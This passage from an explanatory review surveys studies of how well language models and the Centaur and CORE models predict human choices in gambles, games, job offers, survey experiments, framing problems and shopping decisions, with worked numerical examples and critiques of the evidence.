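| Undergraduates, two thirds | 36.7 | about 24 | 21.2 | 17.8 | 9.8 | 35.7 |
| First-year students, two thirds | 29.3 | about 19 | 23.7 | 22.8 | 13.5 | 41.8 |
| Game theory conference, two thirds | 19.0 | about 12 | 5.9 | 7.4 | 2.7 | 37.8 |

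All the models except Llama guessed lower than people did, but anyone trying to win should do that, so low guesses alone don't show that the models overestimated people. GPT-4o and Claude guessed too high against the first-year students, which suggests that they slightly underestimated the students, but they clearly overestimated the conference audience. The headline claim therefore holds for only some of the games. Guesses also varied a lot around the averages, especially Gemini's. They are even less direct evidence of what the models expected from their opponents because the prompt told each model that it belonged to the same group as its opponents and had the same skills. A low guess could come from imitating a clever player rather than from expecting clever opponents.

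The published version of the study used some newer models. According to *Scientists reveal the alien logic of AI* (Dolan, 2026), the winning number was about 13 when the target was half the undergraduates' average guess. Llama 4 Maverick's guesses averaged 2.00, and Claude Sonnet 4's averaged 12.72. Among Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, the larger ones guessed closer to 0.

The models also missed a better strategy for the two-player game, in which the number closest to two thirds of the average wins. With only two players, the lower number always wins. If they pick 30 and 60, for example, the average is 45 and the target is 30. Picking 0 therefore can't lose. Dolan reports that no model explained this correctly. People rarely see it either, and in an earlier experiment 10% of undergraduates picked 0.

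### What newer models choose for themselves

Most later studies of gambling measure the model's own choices. In 2024, GPT-4o predicted that other people would make nearly the same choices it made itself, but newer models may distinguish their own choices from those they predict for others.

In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models and 360 people choices based on three pairs of gambles. The choices of the reasoning models GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with those of a value maximiser. Conversational models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, stayed below 0.5 and were more sensitive to the order and wording of the options. But they weren't much like people either, as the highest correlation between any of these well-known models and people was 0.42, for Claude Haiku 4.5. People's correlation with the value maximiser was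 only 0.14, probably because the researchers had chosen gambles on which people depart from expected value.

Ge and colleagues also compared versions of the same open-weight models, and attributed the shift towards maximising expected value to training in mathematical reasoning. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) likewise found that models which think before answering followed the axioms of rational choice more closely. These models also weighted outcomes nearly in proportion to their probabilities and were only slightly more sensitive to losses than to gains. This is a problem for simulating people, because the training that improves a model at most tasks also makes its choices less like theirs.

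Newer models differ in how strictly they maximise expected value. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports how often models gambled when they could instead take a certain amount or decline the gamble. GPT-5.2 gambled in 99% of cases when the gamble had the higher expected value and 3% when it had the lower. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 84% and 11%. When the expected values were equal, both models showed some caution, gambling about 30% of the time.

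*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) includes a task in which a coin was hidden in one of ten boxes, some red and some blue, and players bet part of their points on the colour of that box. People bet about a quarter of their points when six boxes were the same colour, and bet more as the odds improved. The reasoning models o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 bet about 90% whatever the odds. This is close to the bet that maximises expected value, since even at six to four each extra point bet on the more common colour gains 0.2 points on average (0.6 − 0.4).

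Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, found more mixed results in models from 2023 and 2024. They separated questions about beliefs, which have right answers, from questions about preferences, such as attitudes to risk. Larger and more advanced models answered the belief questions more rationally, and Gemini 1.5 Pro got all ten right. On the preference questions, these models answered more like people. Claude 3 Opus gave the typical human answer to four of the six, while the older Claude 2 did so for only one.

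This seems to contradict the results on choices13k, but the six questions are famous, and the models' training data probably includes people's usual answers to them. Models have less to recall for the thousands of unfamiliar gambles in choices13k. Bini and colleagues suggest instead that training on human feedback makes models' preferences more human. That doesn't explain why GPT-4o, which had such training, followed expected value so closely. Their study also compares each model's answer only with the majority's, so it can't show whether a model represents the minority.

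Outside gambles, models sometimes depart further from the textbook solution than people do. In *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, Teo (2026) argues that models reproduce the standard solutions to well-known games from their training text, while people fall short of them because their ability to compute is limited. The textbook solution to a one-shot prisoner's dilemma is never to cooperate, since each player does better by betraying the other whatever the other does. Yet in a study Teo cites, GPT-3.5 cooperated in 65% of these games, against 37% for people. A tendency to give socially approved answers would explain GPT-3.5's behaviour better than rationality would.

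Even when a model's choices match people's, the reasons may differ. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) found that context influenced models' choices much as it did people's, but that models weighted the options' features differently. For instance, their sensitivity to price was more stable than people's. Such a model could match human choices in one shop but diverge from them when prices changed.

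### Gradual and abrupt changes

The labour-choice results of November 2026 most clearly show the difference between a single answer and the choices of a divided group. Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona repeated an earlier field experiment in which call-centre applicants chose between two jobs with the same work but different pay. One job had standard office hours, and the other had a different arrangement, such as working from home. The experiment showed how many applicants would accept less pay for the arrangement they preferred.

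The researchers gave the language models the same choices at 29 pay gaps and fitted a curve to the answers. After a correction for people who choose at random, the probability of taking the more flexible job is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b × g + c)))

Here, g is how much more the flexible job pays per hour, c reflects its appeal at equal pay, and b controls how sharply choices respond to pay. With c at zero and b at 0.5, lowering g from $1 to −$1 reduces the share who take the flexible job from 62% to 38%. With b at 10, the same change reduces it from nearly 100% to nearly 0%. The applicants' curve was gradual, while the language models' curves looked like steps because each model almost always chose the job it judged better.

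Of the language models, GPT-6 Sol came closest to the applicants, with an average gap of $1.55 an hour between the curves. The gap was $1.14 for the best "decision model", a newer kind of system that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. About 25 to 30% of the applicants seem to have chosen at random, but almost none of the models did. The correction removes random choices from the curves, so a simulation of real applicants would have to add them back.

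A gradual curve can come from applicants who each have a firm limit. Suppose that, of ten applicants, one would give up at most 50 cents an hour to work from home, the next $1, and so on up to $5. Each switches abruptly, but the share choosing to work from home falls by only a tenth at each step. A language model that answers the same question 24 times is more like one of these applicants than like all ten. The experiment asked each model which job it would take, so even a model that could forecast the applicants' curve perfectly might have switched abruptly.

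## Experiments that change the situation

In the job experiment, the pay changed from one choice to the next. Other experiments keep the options the same and change something around them, such as a message people read beforehand or the shop they are standing in. Researchers call the average effect of this change on people's responses the treatment effect. If 40% of people support a policy, and 44% do after reading a message about it, the message has a treatment effect of 4 percentage points. A model can predict roughly how many people support the policy but fail to predict the message's effect.

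### Forecasting the effect of a message

In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 476 treatment effects and 105,165 participants. They asked GPT-4, a model from 2023, to answer as various Americans would after reading each message, and predicted the effects by comparing its average answers between versions of each experiment. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, which equalled or exceeded the accuracy of human forecasters.

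Some of the results might have been in GPT-4's training data, so the researchers looked separately at studies that were still unpublished when that data ended. The correlation for those studies was 0.90. The final version, *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (2026), covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. It also reports high correlations for the unpublished studies, and for open-weight models. Memorised results are therefore an unlikely explanation, although GPT-4's training data probably described many similar experiments.

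GPT-4 was much worse at predicting how large the effects were. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, notes that its estimates were about twice the real size. Doubling every estimate doesn't change the correlation. If three messages raise support by 1, 2 and 4 points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 8, the correlation is perfect, and someone who only wants the best message would still pick the right one. But the number of participants a study needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so a researcher who relied on the doubled estimate would recruit a quarter of the people required.

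The correlation also pools effects from many different experiments. Part of it can come from a model recognising that people are easier to influence on some topics than others, even if the model cannot rank several messages on the same topic. Megastudies are a harder test because they compare many treatments at once. In 15 megastudies covering 606 effects, GPT-4's correlations were lower, though similar to those of pooled expert forecasts.

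Models can underestimate effects too. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* describes a test in which GPT-4o-mini predicted how often a typical user would click on different versions of news headlines. Its predictions recovered only 39% of the real effect. Halving every forecast to correct for overestimation would make this underestimate worse.

Forecasts are less reliable when the effect of one thing depends on another, which statisticians call an interaction. For example, a discount might attract new customers but annoy regular ones. *Can AI Replace Human Subjects?* (2024) repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 in place of the participants, and GPT-4 reproduced 76% of 618 main effects. According to *The AI interviewer*, GPT-4 reproduced only 47% of the interactions. Interactions are also harder to establish in people, so some of those in the original studies may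 have been flukes. Still, an if-then pattern is an interaction between a person and a situation, so GPT-4's weakness with interactions matters more here than its success with main effects.

### Realistic answers with the wrong effects

Suppose 40% of people sign a petition, and 45% sign it if they read a leaflet first. One model predicts 41% in both cases, and another predicts 60% and 65%. The first model's predictions are much closer to the real numbers but wrongly imply that the leaflet has no effect. The second model's predictions are both 20 points too high but include the correct 5-point increase.

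Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, found that this happens in practice. They used data from 59,508 people in 62 countries in an experiment that tested 11 ways of promoting concern about the climate. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku simulated each person's belief in climate change, support for climate policies and environmental action, on scales from 0 to 100. The simulated answers were 24 to 26 points from the real ones on average, about as close as the predictions of simple regressions fitted to human data. But the models' estimates of the treatment effects were off by about 9 points, twice as much as the regressions' estimates.

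When Li and Ji showed the models examples from similar respondents, the individual answers became more accurate, but the errors in estimating the experimental effects grew in eight of the nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku's predictions of action, the error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. A different prompt, which had the models reason from people's values and beliefs to their actions, reduced the errors in eight of the nine combinations. A researcher with no experimental results to check against would probably have picked the first prompt.

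The models did worst on actions, and they tied actions too closely to attitudes. Belief in climate change correlated with action at only 0.11 among the real participants, but at 0.39 in GPT-4o-mini's simulations. LaPiere's hotel study contradicted the assumption that actions follow attitudes so closely. This assumption can't fully explain the models' errors, however, because the prompt that gave the most accurate effects also raised the correlation to 0.75. Telling the model that behaviour usually changes less than attitudes improved its estimate for one message, barely changed it for another and made it much worse for a third.

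Li and Ji also rewrote three of the messages to argue the opposite. The predicted effects on attitudes generally fell, as they should, but the predicted effects on action did not change in a consistent direction. The models seem to have represented what the messages argued, but not clearly what the messages would lead people to do.

### Two vaccination trials

*Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues, 2026) compared model predictions with official vaccination records from two field trials, one in Sweden and one in rural Ghana. A model read a description of each participant and any message or payment they had received, and gave the probability that they would get a COVID-19 vaccine. The researchers set aside 60% of each trial's data to test the predictions.

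In the Swedish test sample, a payment of 200 kronor raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points. GPT-4o predicted 4.2, but it may have recalled this number, because it was trained after the trial was published and 4.2 was the published figure for the whole trial. Exposure doesn't guarantee recall, however, since the open-weight model OLMo 2 has the trial in its training data and didn't reproduce the results. Four open-weight models fine-tuned on related surveys and vaccination experiments predicted effects of 45, 20, 8 and −5 percentage points for the same payment.

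Batistoni and colleagues then fine-tuned these four models on a fifth of the trial, which served as a pilot. The predicted vaccination rates became about as accurate as chance variation in the sample allowed, but the predicted effects mostly reproduced those in the pilot. The payment had raised vaccination by only 1.6 points in the pilot, and the models trained on the pilot alone predicted an increase of 1.6 to 2.8 points in the test sample. In Ghana, the larger of two cash payments appeared to lower vaccination by 6.9 points in the pilot, which had only ten or eleven villages for each treatment, but raised it by 11.2 points in the test villages.

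A forecast of no effect did about as well as the models trained on the pilot. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use the models, but it's weaker evidence about what they had learned. The real effects were so uncertain, especially in Ghana, that the trials couldn't distinguish a model that understood the treatments from one that ignored them. The Swedish models had some success predicting individual outcomes. They cut squared error by 15 to 17% compared with predicting the average rate for each person's treatment, but a regression on four questions about vaccines did almost as well.

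These results seem to conflict with GPT-4's high correlations. Part of the reason may be that Hewitt and colleagues studied survey experiments, whereas a vaccination trial measures whether people go to a clinic. The studies also used different models and measures of success. Neither Li and Ji nor Batistoni and colleagues tested a frontier model from 2026, so current models may forecast actions better than the ones they tested.

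### Lives saved and lives lost

Changing the wording is a simpler treatment. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) tested models on the disease problem and three similar ones, about a reserve fund, storm damage and a wildfire. Each problem had two versions, one describing what would be saved and the other what would be lost. The models were GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3 235B and Llama 4 Maverick, and all answered without first working through the problem.

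All six models chose the safe option less often when the options were worded as losses. The gap ranged from 27 percentage points for Gemini to 79 for Llama. Kahneman and Tversky's respondents showed a gap of 50 points, so some models exaggerate the effect. Reasoning models may not show it at all, as Chandramouli and Gernand note that gain or loss wording didn't change the choices of the reasoning models in Ge and colleagues' study of gambles.

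The researchers also let the models read up to four of seven cards about the options, on topics such as cost, timing and the worst case. GPT-4.1's gap fell from 62 points to 11 with two cards and 4 with four. GPT-4o-mini's fell from 60 to 36 with two cards, then rose to 66 with four. Most of the cards gave reasons against the gamble, which could have shrunk GPT-4.1's gap without making it less sensitive to wording. GPT-4.1 already chose the safe option every time under the "saved" wording, so reasons against the gamble could only move its answers under the "lost" wording closer to those.

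Chandramouli and Gernand also gave the original problems to 198 students. When students opened at most one card before deciding, their decisions showed a 19-point gap, but there was no clear gap when they opened more. But the students chose how many cards to open, and all of them saw the "saved" problems first, so the cards may not have caused the difference.

### How a shop can change what someone buys

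The framing studies recorded only which option a model picked. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Johnathan Sun, Andrei Shleifer and Yonatan Belinkov, September 2026) also measured how much weight models gave to price and quality, using a theory of choice by the economist Pedro Bordalo and colleagues.

The theory says that a shopper values an item as follows:

value = (quality weight × quality) − (price weight × price)

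The setting changes how much weight a shopper gives to quality and price. The shopper first decides what kind of purchase this is by comparing the setting with purchases they remember. In a farm shop, jam resembles past treats, so the shopper pays more attention to quality. In a convenience store, it resembles past errands, so price matters more. Researchers call treats hedonic purchases and errands functional ones.

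Suppose a standard jam has a quality of 4 and costs $3, while a fancy one has a quality of 7 and costs $7. In the farm shop, quality has a weight of 2 and price has a weight of 1. In the convenience store, these weights are swapped.

| Setting | Value of the standard jam | Value of the fancy jam | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farm shop | (2 × 4) − (1 × 3) = 5 | (2 × 7) − (1 × 7) = 7 | Fancy |
| Convenience store | (1 × 4) − (2 × 3) = −2 | (1 × 7) − (2 × 7) = −7 | Standard |

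The jams and their prices are identical in both shops, but the shopper's choice flips. (The negative values don't matter, since the shopper only compares the two.)

A model could make the same two choices for a different reason. Suppose both its weights are always 1, and the farm shop adds 2 to the value of whichever jam is fancier. In the convenience store, the standard jam has a value of 1 and the fancy one 0, so the model picks the standard jam. In the farm shop, the fancy jam's value rises to 2, so the model picks that one. Anyone who checked only these choices would conclude that the model responds to the setting as the shopper does.

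Now the farm shop replaces its fancy jam with a better one, which has a quality of 10 and costs $12. The shopper values it at (2 × 10) − 12 = 8, above the standard jam's 5, and buys it. The model assigns it a value of 10 − 12 + 2 = 0, below the standard jam's 1, and predicts that the shopper will buy the standard jam. An extra point of quality is worth $2 to the shopper in this shop, but the model counts it as only $1, so the error grows as the difference in quality between the jams increases.

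### The same choices with different weights

Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov tested 12 models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and smaller models from the Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families. Their roughly 140,000 trials covered 100 products, from dish soap to watercolour paints. In each trial, a shopper described the purchase and asked the model to choose between a standard item and a more expensive, better one.

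Five pairs of cues varied the setting. Someone buying a chef's knife might be browsing a specialist shop's page with staff picks or a comparison page sorted by price. They might be paying with a gift card or from a current account. The knife might be a reward after a demanding project or an ordinary purchase. The cues never mentioned the price or quality of either knife.

Every model chose the premium item more often with the hedonic cues than with the functional ones, on average more than twice as often. The idea of a deserved treat had the largest effect, more than tripling the share of premium choices, while the gift card raised it by about a third. The models already tended to choose the premium item without any cue, so most of the difference came from the functional cues lowering that share.

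To measure the price and quality weights, the researchers raised the premium item's price in steps up to double, and separately varied the description of its quality. If a cue reduces the price weight, the same price rise should cause a smaller drop in the model's probability of choosing the premium item. They could do this for only ten of the models, because the probabilities behind the answers aren't available for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

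In theory, a hedonic cue should make a shopper more sensitive to quality and less sensitive to price. Only 26% of the 50 combinations of model and cue pair showed both changes, while 62% showed one and 12% moved the wrong way on both. If each sensitivity had been equally likely to move in either direction, independently of the other, 25% would have shown both changes. The models' choices almost always shifted in the expected direction, but the changes in sensitivity that are supposed to explain this shift occurred together about as often as expected by chance.

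The models still responded sensibly to price and quality. Doubling the premium item's price relative to the standard one's made them 15 points less likely to choose it, and doubling its relative quality made them 44 points more likely to. They also did something like the theory's first step, in which the shopper decides what kind of purchase this is. When the researchers put eight other purchases before a question with no cue of its own, the models chose the premium item 49% of the time if all eight were functional and 74% of the time if all were hedonic. Cues had the most influence on products that are neither clearly practical nor clearly a treat. A model that only added a fixed bonus, like the one in the jam example, wouldn't show this last pattern so readily, so the real models are doing something more complicated.

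### Larger models and longer reasoning

The theory attributes people's sensitivity to context partly to limited attention. If models had the same limitation, larger ones and those that reason at length should be less sensitive. The results don't show this. The two largest Qwen 3 models were less sensitive than the two smallest, but the largest Gemma 3 model was about three times as sensitive as the smallest. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash were more sensitive than the largest Qwen 3 model.

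Chain-of-thought didn't reduce the effect on choices in any of the four Qwen 3 models, and increased it in two. It made the weights change as the theory predicts in all four models for only one pair of cues. In those cues, the shopper says outright that they are thinking about how the product would improve their experience, or about the practical trade-offs. For the other cues, its effects were inconsistent. Reasoning may help a model follow a description of how someone is thinking, but the model apparently can't reliably infer what the shopper will care about from a gift card or a shop page.

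### Advice and missing shoppers

Each prompt ended with the shopper asking "Which option should I choose?", so the models were giving advice, and the experiment didn't test whether they could predict what the shopper would buy. If a customer says she has earned a treat, a good shop assistant may well suggest the better knife, whatever she would have bought on her own. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov raise a similar possibility, that models infer what the user wants and tailor their choices to it. This could explain why the strongest models were among the most sensitive.

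No group of people answered the same questions either. The human pattern comes from the theory and from earlier studies of shopping, which used similar cues but not these products and descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the products and adapted the cues to them, and GPT-5.4 scored the quality. Real shoppers might also fail to change both weights for some cues, or might disagree about which knife is better. The gift card's small effect on the models, for example, looks like a failure because similar treatments have had substantial effects on people. But without shoppers who saw the same knives at the same prices, it's impossible to say how large the effect should have been.

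## Centaur, a model trained on human choices

The models in the shopping study had learned about people mainly from ordinary writing. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) instead trained a model, Centaur, directly on records of what people chose. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, they presented it as a step towards a unified theory of the mind. Other researchers soon asked whether Centaur understands the experiments whose results it predicts.

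### Ten million choices as text

Centaur's training data, Psych-101, contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments. Most of the experiments concern learning and decision-making, with tasks such as choosing between gambles, memorising lists, or finding out by trial and error which of several slot machines pays best. Binz and colleagues wrote out each person's session as a single text, with the instructions, everything the person saw, each choice and its outcome. In a task about planting trees, a typical entry describes a tree with a certain number of leaves and branches in the north garden. The participant presses J to reject it, gets no points, and learns that planting it would have earned 50.

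The researchers started from Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from 2024. They left its original parameters unchanged and trained additional ones equal to 0.15% of the total. The training scored Centaur only on its predictions of participants' choices, so it did not learn to predict how experimenters write instructions.

Binz and colleagues scored a model with the same penalty used in training, averaged over all N choices, where p is the probability the model gave to what the person actually chose:

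score = −(1/N) × Σ ln(p)

A lower score is better. A choice to which the model gave a probability of 80% adds 0.22 to the sum, and one to which it gave 20% adds 1.61. Giving each of two options 50% always adds 0.69. The measure penalises a model that gives one option a high probability when people are divided, as models often did in the studies of gambles and jobs.

### New people, new stories and new tasks

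Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the other 10%. They compared it with plain Llama and with cognitive models, which are short formulas that psychologists devised for particular kinds of experiment. They then tested Centaur on experiments that were not in the training data.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
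| Familiar task, new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Slot-machine game with a third option | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

A score of 0.44 means that Centaur gave the actual choice a typical probability of 64%, compared with 57% for the cognitive models. Centaur did better in all but one of the experiments that had a cognitive model to compare against. The new cover story replaced spaceships looking for treasure with magic carpets.

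The comparison puts the cognitive models at a disadvantage. Each used one set of parameters for everybody, whereas Centaur's input included a person's earlier choices, so its predictions could adapt to that person. Psychologists usually fit such models to each participant separately, as Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*.

The result on logical reasoning is also less clear than it looks. The questions came from a law school admission test, and guessing among the five answers would score 1.61, slightly better than Centaur did. But Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, note that a companion experiment on grammar also asked people to estimate their own results. If the logic experiment did the same, those estimates would be harder to predict than the answers and would have worsened Centaur's score.

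Later work supports some transfer to new tasks. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested Centaur on tasks it had not seen in training, taken from Psych-201, a larger successor to Psych-101. Its predictions were better than Llama's by an average of 0.28 standard deviations, a fairly small effect. They also found that the usual training of chatbots and reasoning models made them worse at predicting people's choices.

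Oh and Gobet found weaker transfer in smaller models. They trained 14 models, with 135 million to 14 billion parameters, on Psych-101. All 14 predicted the choices of new people in familiar experiments better than the best model without this training, but only three beat it on 18 experiments outside Psych-101.

### Removing the instructions

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, reasoned that a model that understands a task should do badly when nobody tells it what the task is. They altered Centaur's input in three ways:

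- They removed the instructions and kept the record of what the participant saw, chose and earned.
- They removed everything except the choices themselves, leaving a string such as J, J, I, J.
- They replaced the instructions with a false one, which told the model to output J every time a choice came up and to ignore everything else.

Liu and Ding tested Centaur with altered inputs on four tasks, including the garden task. It still predicted people's choices better than the cognitive models on all four tasks, both without instructions and with a false instruction. Given only the choices, it beat them on two. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues. However, it did significantly better with the true instructions and full record than with any of the altered inputs, and they accept that it remains sensitive to context.

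Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* misreported this test in two ways. It gave the false instruction as "Please choose option A", but the instruction named J. It also reported that Centaur kept choosing the correct answers, but the score measured how well Centaur predicted people's choices, whether or not those were correct.

Xie and Zhu (2025) had already raised the same suspicion in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, which separated the task description from the history of choices. Centaur beat the cognitive models on some tasks without the description, but did worse on others without the history. Xie and Zhu argue that much of its advantage comes from patterns in the order of people's choices.

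### Ignoring the task or learning people's habits

The cognitive models were easy to beat on Liu and Ding's four tasks. These were the tasks on which they had trailed Centaur by the most, and some of their published scores, which Oh and Gobet list, were poor.

| Task | Guessing | Cognitive model | Llama | Centaur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garden task | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Learning several tasks by trial and error | 1.10 | 1.04 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
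| Judgments from several clues | 2.20 | 1.92 | 1.28 | 1.12 |
| Slot machines with similar neighbours | 3.40 | 2.76 | 2.45 | 1.83 |

In the garden task, random guessing would have beaten the cognitive model. Plain Llama, which was not trained on human choices, beat the cognitive models on all four tasks, so it is a harder standard. Centaur beat Llama on only two of the tasks when its instructions were missing or false.

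The false instruction is also a questionable test of understanding. Centaur predicts what a participant will do, and in these texts the participant is told always to press J but repeatedly presses I. Anyone who saw this would expect the participant to keep ignoring the instruction. Only the first few choices are informative, because the model has little besides the instruction to base those predictions on. Liu and Ding report averages over whole sessions, which would hide an early preference for J.

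Their results with the choices alone are more informative, since that input contains nothing about trees or points. People have habits in how they repeat and alternate choices, and Centaur may have learned these rather than a trick that works whatever the task. Suppose someone repeats their previous choice 80% of the time. A model that has learned only this fact about the person scores 0.50 (−0.8 × ln 0.8 − 0.2 × ln 0.2), well below the 0.69 for guessing.

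A participant may also keep pressing J because J keeps producing rewards. In that case, the sequence of choices partly reflects the rewards, and a model given only these choices can benefit from that information without representing rewards. Its predictions will then fail as soon as the rewards change and the participant has reason to switch.

### Hiding what participants saw

Oh and Gobet tested more directly what such models use. They took eight of their own Centaur-style models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and removed information step by step in 27 experiments. The crucial step kept the layout of every sentence but replaced its content with placeholders, so that a participant saw "a shape" or won "some points". They measured how much of the model's advantage over guessing survived:

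share retained = (guessing score − new score) / (guessing score − original score)

| What the model could read | Share retained |
|---|---|
| Everything | 100% |
| Everything except the instructions | 84% |
| Layout and choices, with the content hidden | −12% |
| Choices only | −26% |

The last two inputs also included a short statement of which responses were possible. Negative values mean that the models did worse than guessing. On average, these models depended heavily on what participants saw and what happened after each choice. Centaur showed the same pattern on the garden task. In Oh and Gobet's rerun, it scored 0.49 with or without the instructions. When they hid the content or left only the choices, it scored 0.69, which is no better than guessing.

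This rules out the idea that the models predict from choice history alone in most experiments. It doesn't show that choice history contains little information, because the models had never trained on sentences full of placeholders, which may have made their predictions worse. A model trained on the stripped texts might predict quite well.

The instructions mattered little, as Liu and Ding had found. One likely reason is that everybody in an experiment reads much the same instructions, and the rest of the text usually shows what the task is. Someone who joined the garden task halfway through, for example, could soon work out that some trees earn points and others don't. Training on Psych-101 therefore does little to make a model rely on the instructions, whether or not it could understand them.

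### Predicting the next choice and playing the whole game

A model can also predict each of a person's choices well and still fail to behave like a person when it makes all the choices itself. Suppose one of two slot machines pays more often for the first 50 rounds and the other does after that. A participant uses the first machine for 55 rounds, notices the change and uses the second for the remaining 45. A program that always predicts a repeat of the last choice is right 98 times out of 99, but it would never switch machines if it played the game itself.

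Namazova and colleagues tested Centaur on a game like this by feeding its own choices back to it instead of a person's. Centaur predicted the choices of a simulated learner, a simple learning program, better than Llama did. But when Centaur played the game itself, it adapted less to the change than the simulated learner did, and in some runs it never switched. The test did not compare Centaur's play with people's.

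They found a similar problem in a game from Centaur's training data, in which players have either one or six free choices left. With six, people try uncertain options more often because they have time to use what they learn. Centaur predicted people's choices about as well as the cognitive model, but didn't show this effect when it played the game itself. Binz and colleagues had reported more human-like results from the same game, with Centaur averaging 54.1 points and people 52.8. Both findings can be true because players can earn similar totals while exploring at different times.

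### Prediction and explanation

*Centaur: A model without a theory* objects more broadly that Binz and colleagues didn't put Centaur through severe tests, that successful prediction isn't successful explanation, and that nothing in the model imposes the basic limits of a human mind. According to a news report quoted in ArnoldIT's *the human mind in software it is alive* (2025), Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues found that Centaur could exceed one of these limits, recalling up to 256 digits when people typically manage about seven.

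Yet Centaur predicts people well in the digit-recall experiment in Psych-101, where it scored 0.55 and the cognitive model 0.94. The recorded sessions presumably contained lists near the limit of what people can remember, so Centaur could learn how people fail on those lists without acquiring a limited memory. Its predictions would then be reliable only for lists of about that length, whereas a theory of memory should also cover much longer lists.

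Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) argue in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* that quite different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. They gave other language models a description of the spaceship task, without training them on people's choices. These models fit human behaviour almost as well as Centaur did, and in some comparisons the difference wasn't statistically significant.

A model that does not itself explain behaviour may still help researchers find an explanation. Binz and colleagues showed this with an experiment in which people chose between two products, each rated good or bad by four experts of differing reliability. From the data, DeepSeek-R1 generated the hypothesis that people pick the product with more good ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. The researchers then looked for choices that Centaur predicted well but this rule did not. In these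 cases, people chose the product with fewer good ratings because a more reliable expert had rated it good.

The researchers therefore replaced the strict rule with a mixture:

value = σ × (ratings weighted by reliability) + (1 − σ) × (number of good ratings)

The reliability weights were 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Suppose only the best expert likes product A, while the second and third like product B. A has a value of 1 whatever σ is, and B has a value of 2 − 1.25σ, so people prefer A if σ is above 0.8. The new formula fitted the choices as well as Centaur did and is easy to understand. Centaur's training data included this experiment, though with other participants. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) extended the approach to a close variant that wasn't in the training data, but recommends turning to human participants as tasks get further from that data.

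Oh and Gobet see this as the proper use of such models. If a model predicts some choices much better than the best theory does, those choices contain a pattern the theory doesn't account for. The gap in accuracy shows how much remains to be explained, but doesn't provide the explanation.

### A much smaller model

Live Science asked Centaur's developers about Liu and Ding's findings but had received no response when it published. Perhaps the closest thing to a reply came in October 2026, when two of the developers, Binz and Schulz, introduced a very different model called CORE, which they built from established psychological ideas. In *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale*, Binz and Schulz (2026) call Centaur a "black box". CORE has 452,608 parameters, compared with about 70 billion in Centaur. It stores associations in memory, lets them fade, and records mainly what it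 failed to predict.

Binz and Schulz trained CORE on about 7 million choices from Psych-201. On new sessions from the same experiments, its total score works out at about 0.44 per choice, against 0.65 for Centaur, and CORE did better in 47 of 62 studies. The comparison gives CORE an advantage, because Centaur was trained only on the older Psych-101, which lacks some of these experiments.

Even so, CORE's success matters for the dispute about understanding. CORE was trained only on transcripts of experiments, encoded as sequences of speech sounds, so it can hardly understand instructions as a person does. If it can still predict choices this well, a good score on familiar experiments is weak evidence that any model understands them.

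Binz and Schulz also had CORE simulate the participants, the kind of test that Namazova and colleagues had called for. It reproduced 50 of 67 effects from the original studies. It failed to reproduce several context effects, including people's shift towards quality over price when an inferior third product is added, and the effect of wording on choices in moral dilemmas. Binz and Schulz suggest that many of its failures on language and social judgment come from a lack of everyday knowledge. Llama has much more of that knowledge, which may be a good reason to start from a language model when the setting matters.

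### Changing only the instructions

A better test of whether a model uses the task instructions would change them so that people behave differently. In the garden task, one group could try to earn as many points as possible and another as few as possible, with the same trees, buttons and outcomes. A model that uses the instructions would predict opposite responses from the two groups as soon as it had seen which trees earn points, before a participant's own choices revealed the goal, while a model that ignores them would make the same opening predictions for both. Both groups need real participants, because some people will misread or forget the instructions, and a good model should predict that too.

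Researchers already have data for a subtler version. In an experiment based on the spaceship task, people planned ahead more when given more intuitive instructions. CORE did not reproduce this effect. Running Centaur on both sets of instructions, with its own choices fed back to it, would show whether the more intuitive instructions change how it plays when it has no human choices to copy.

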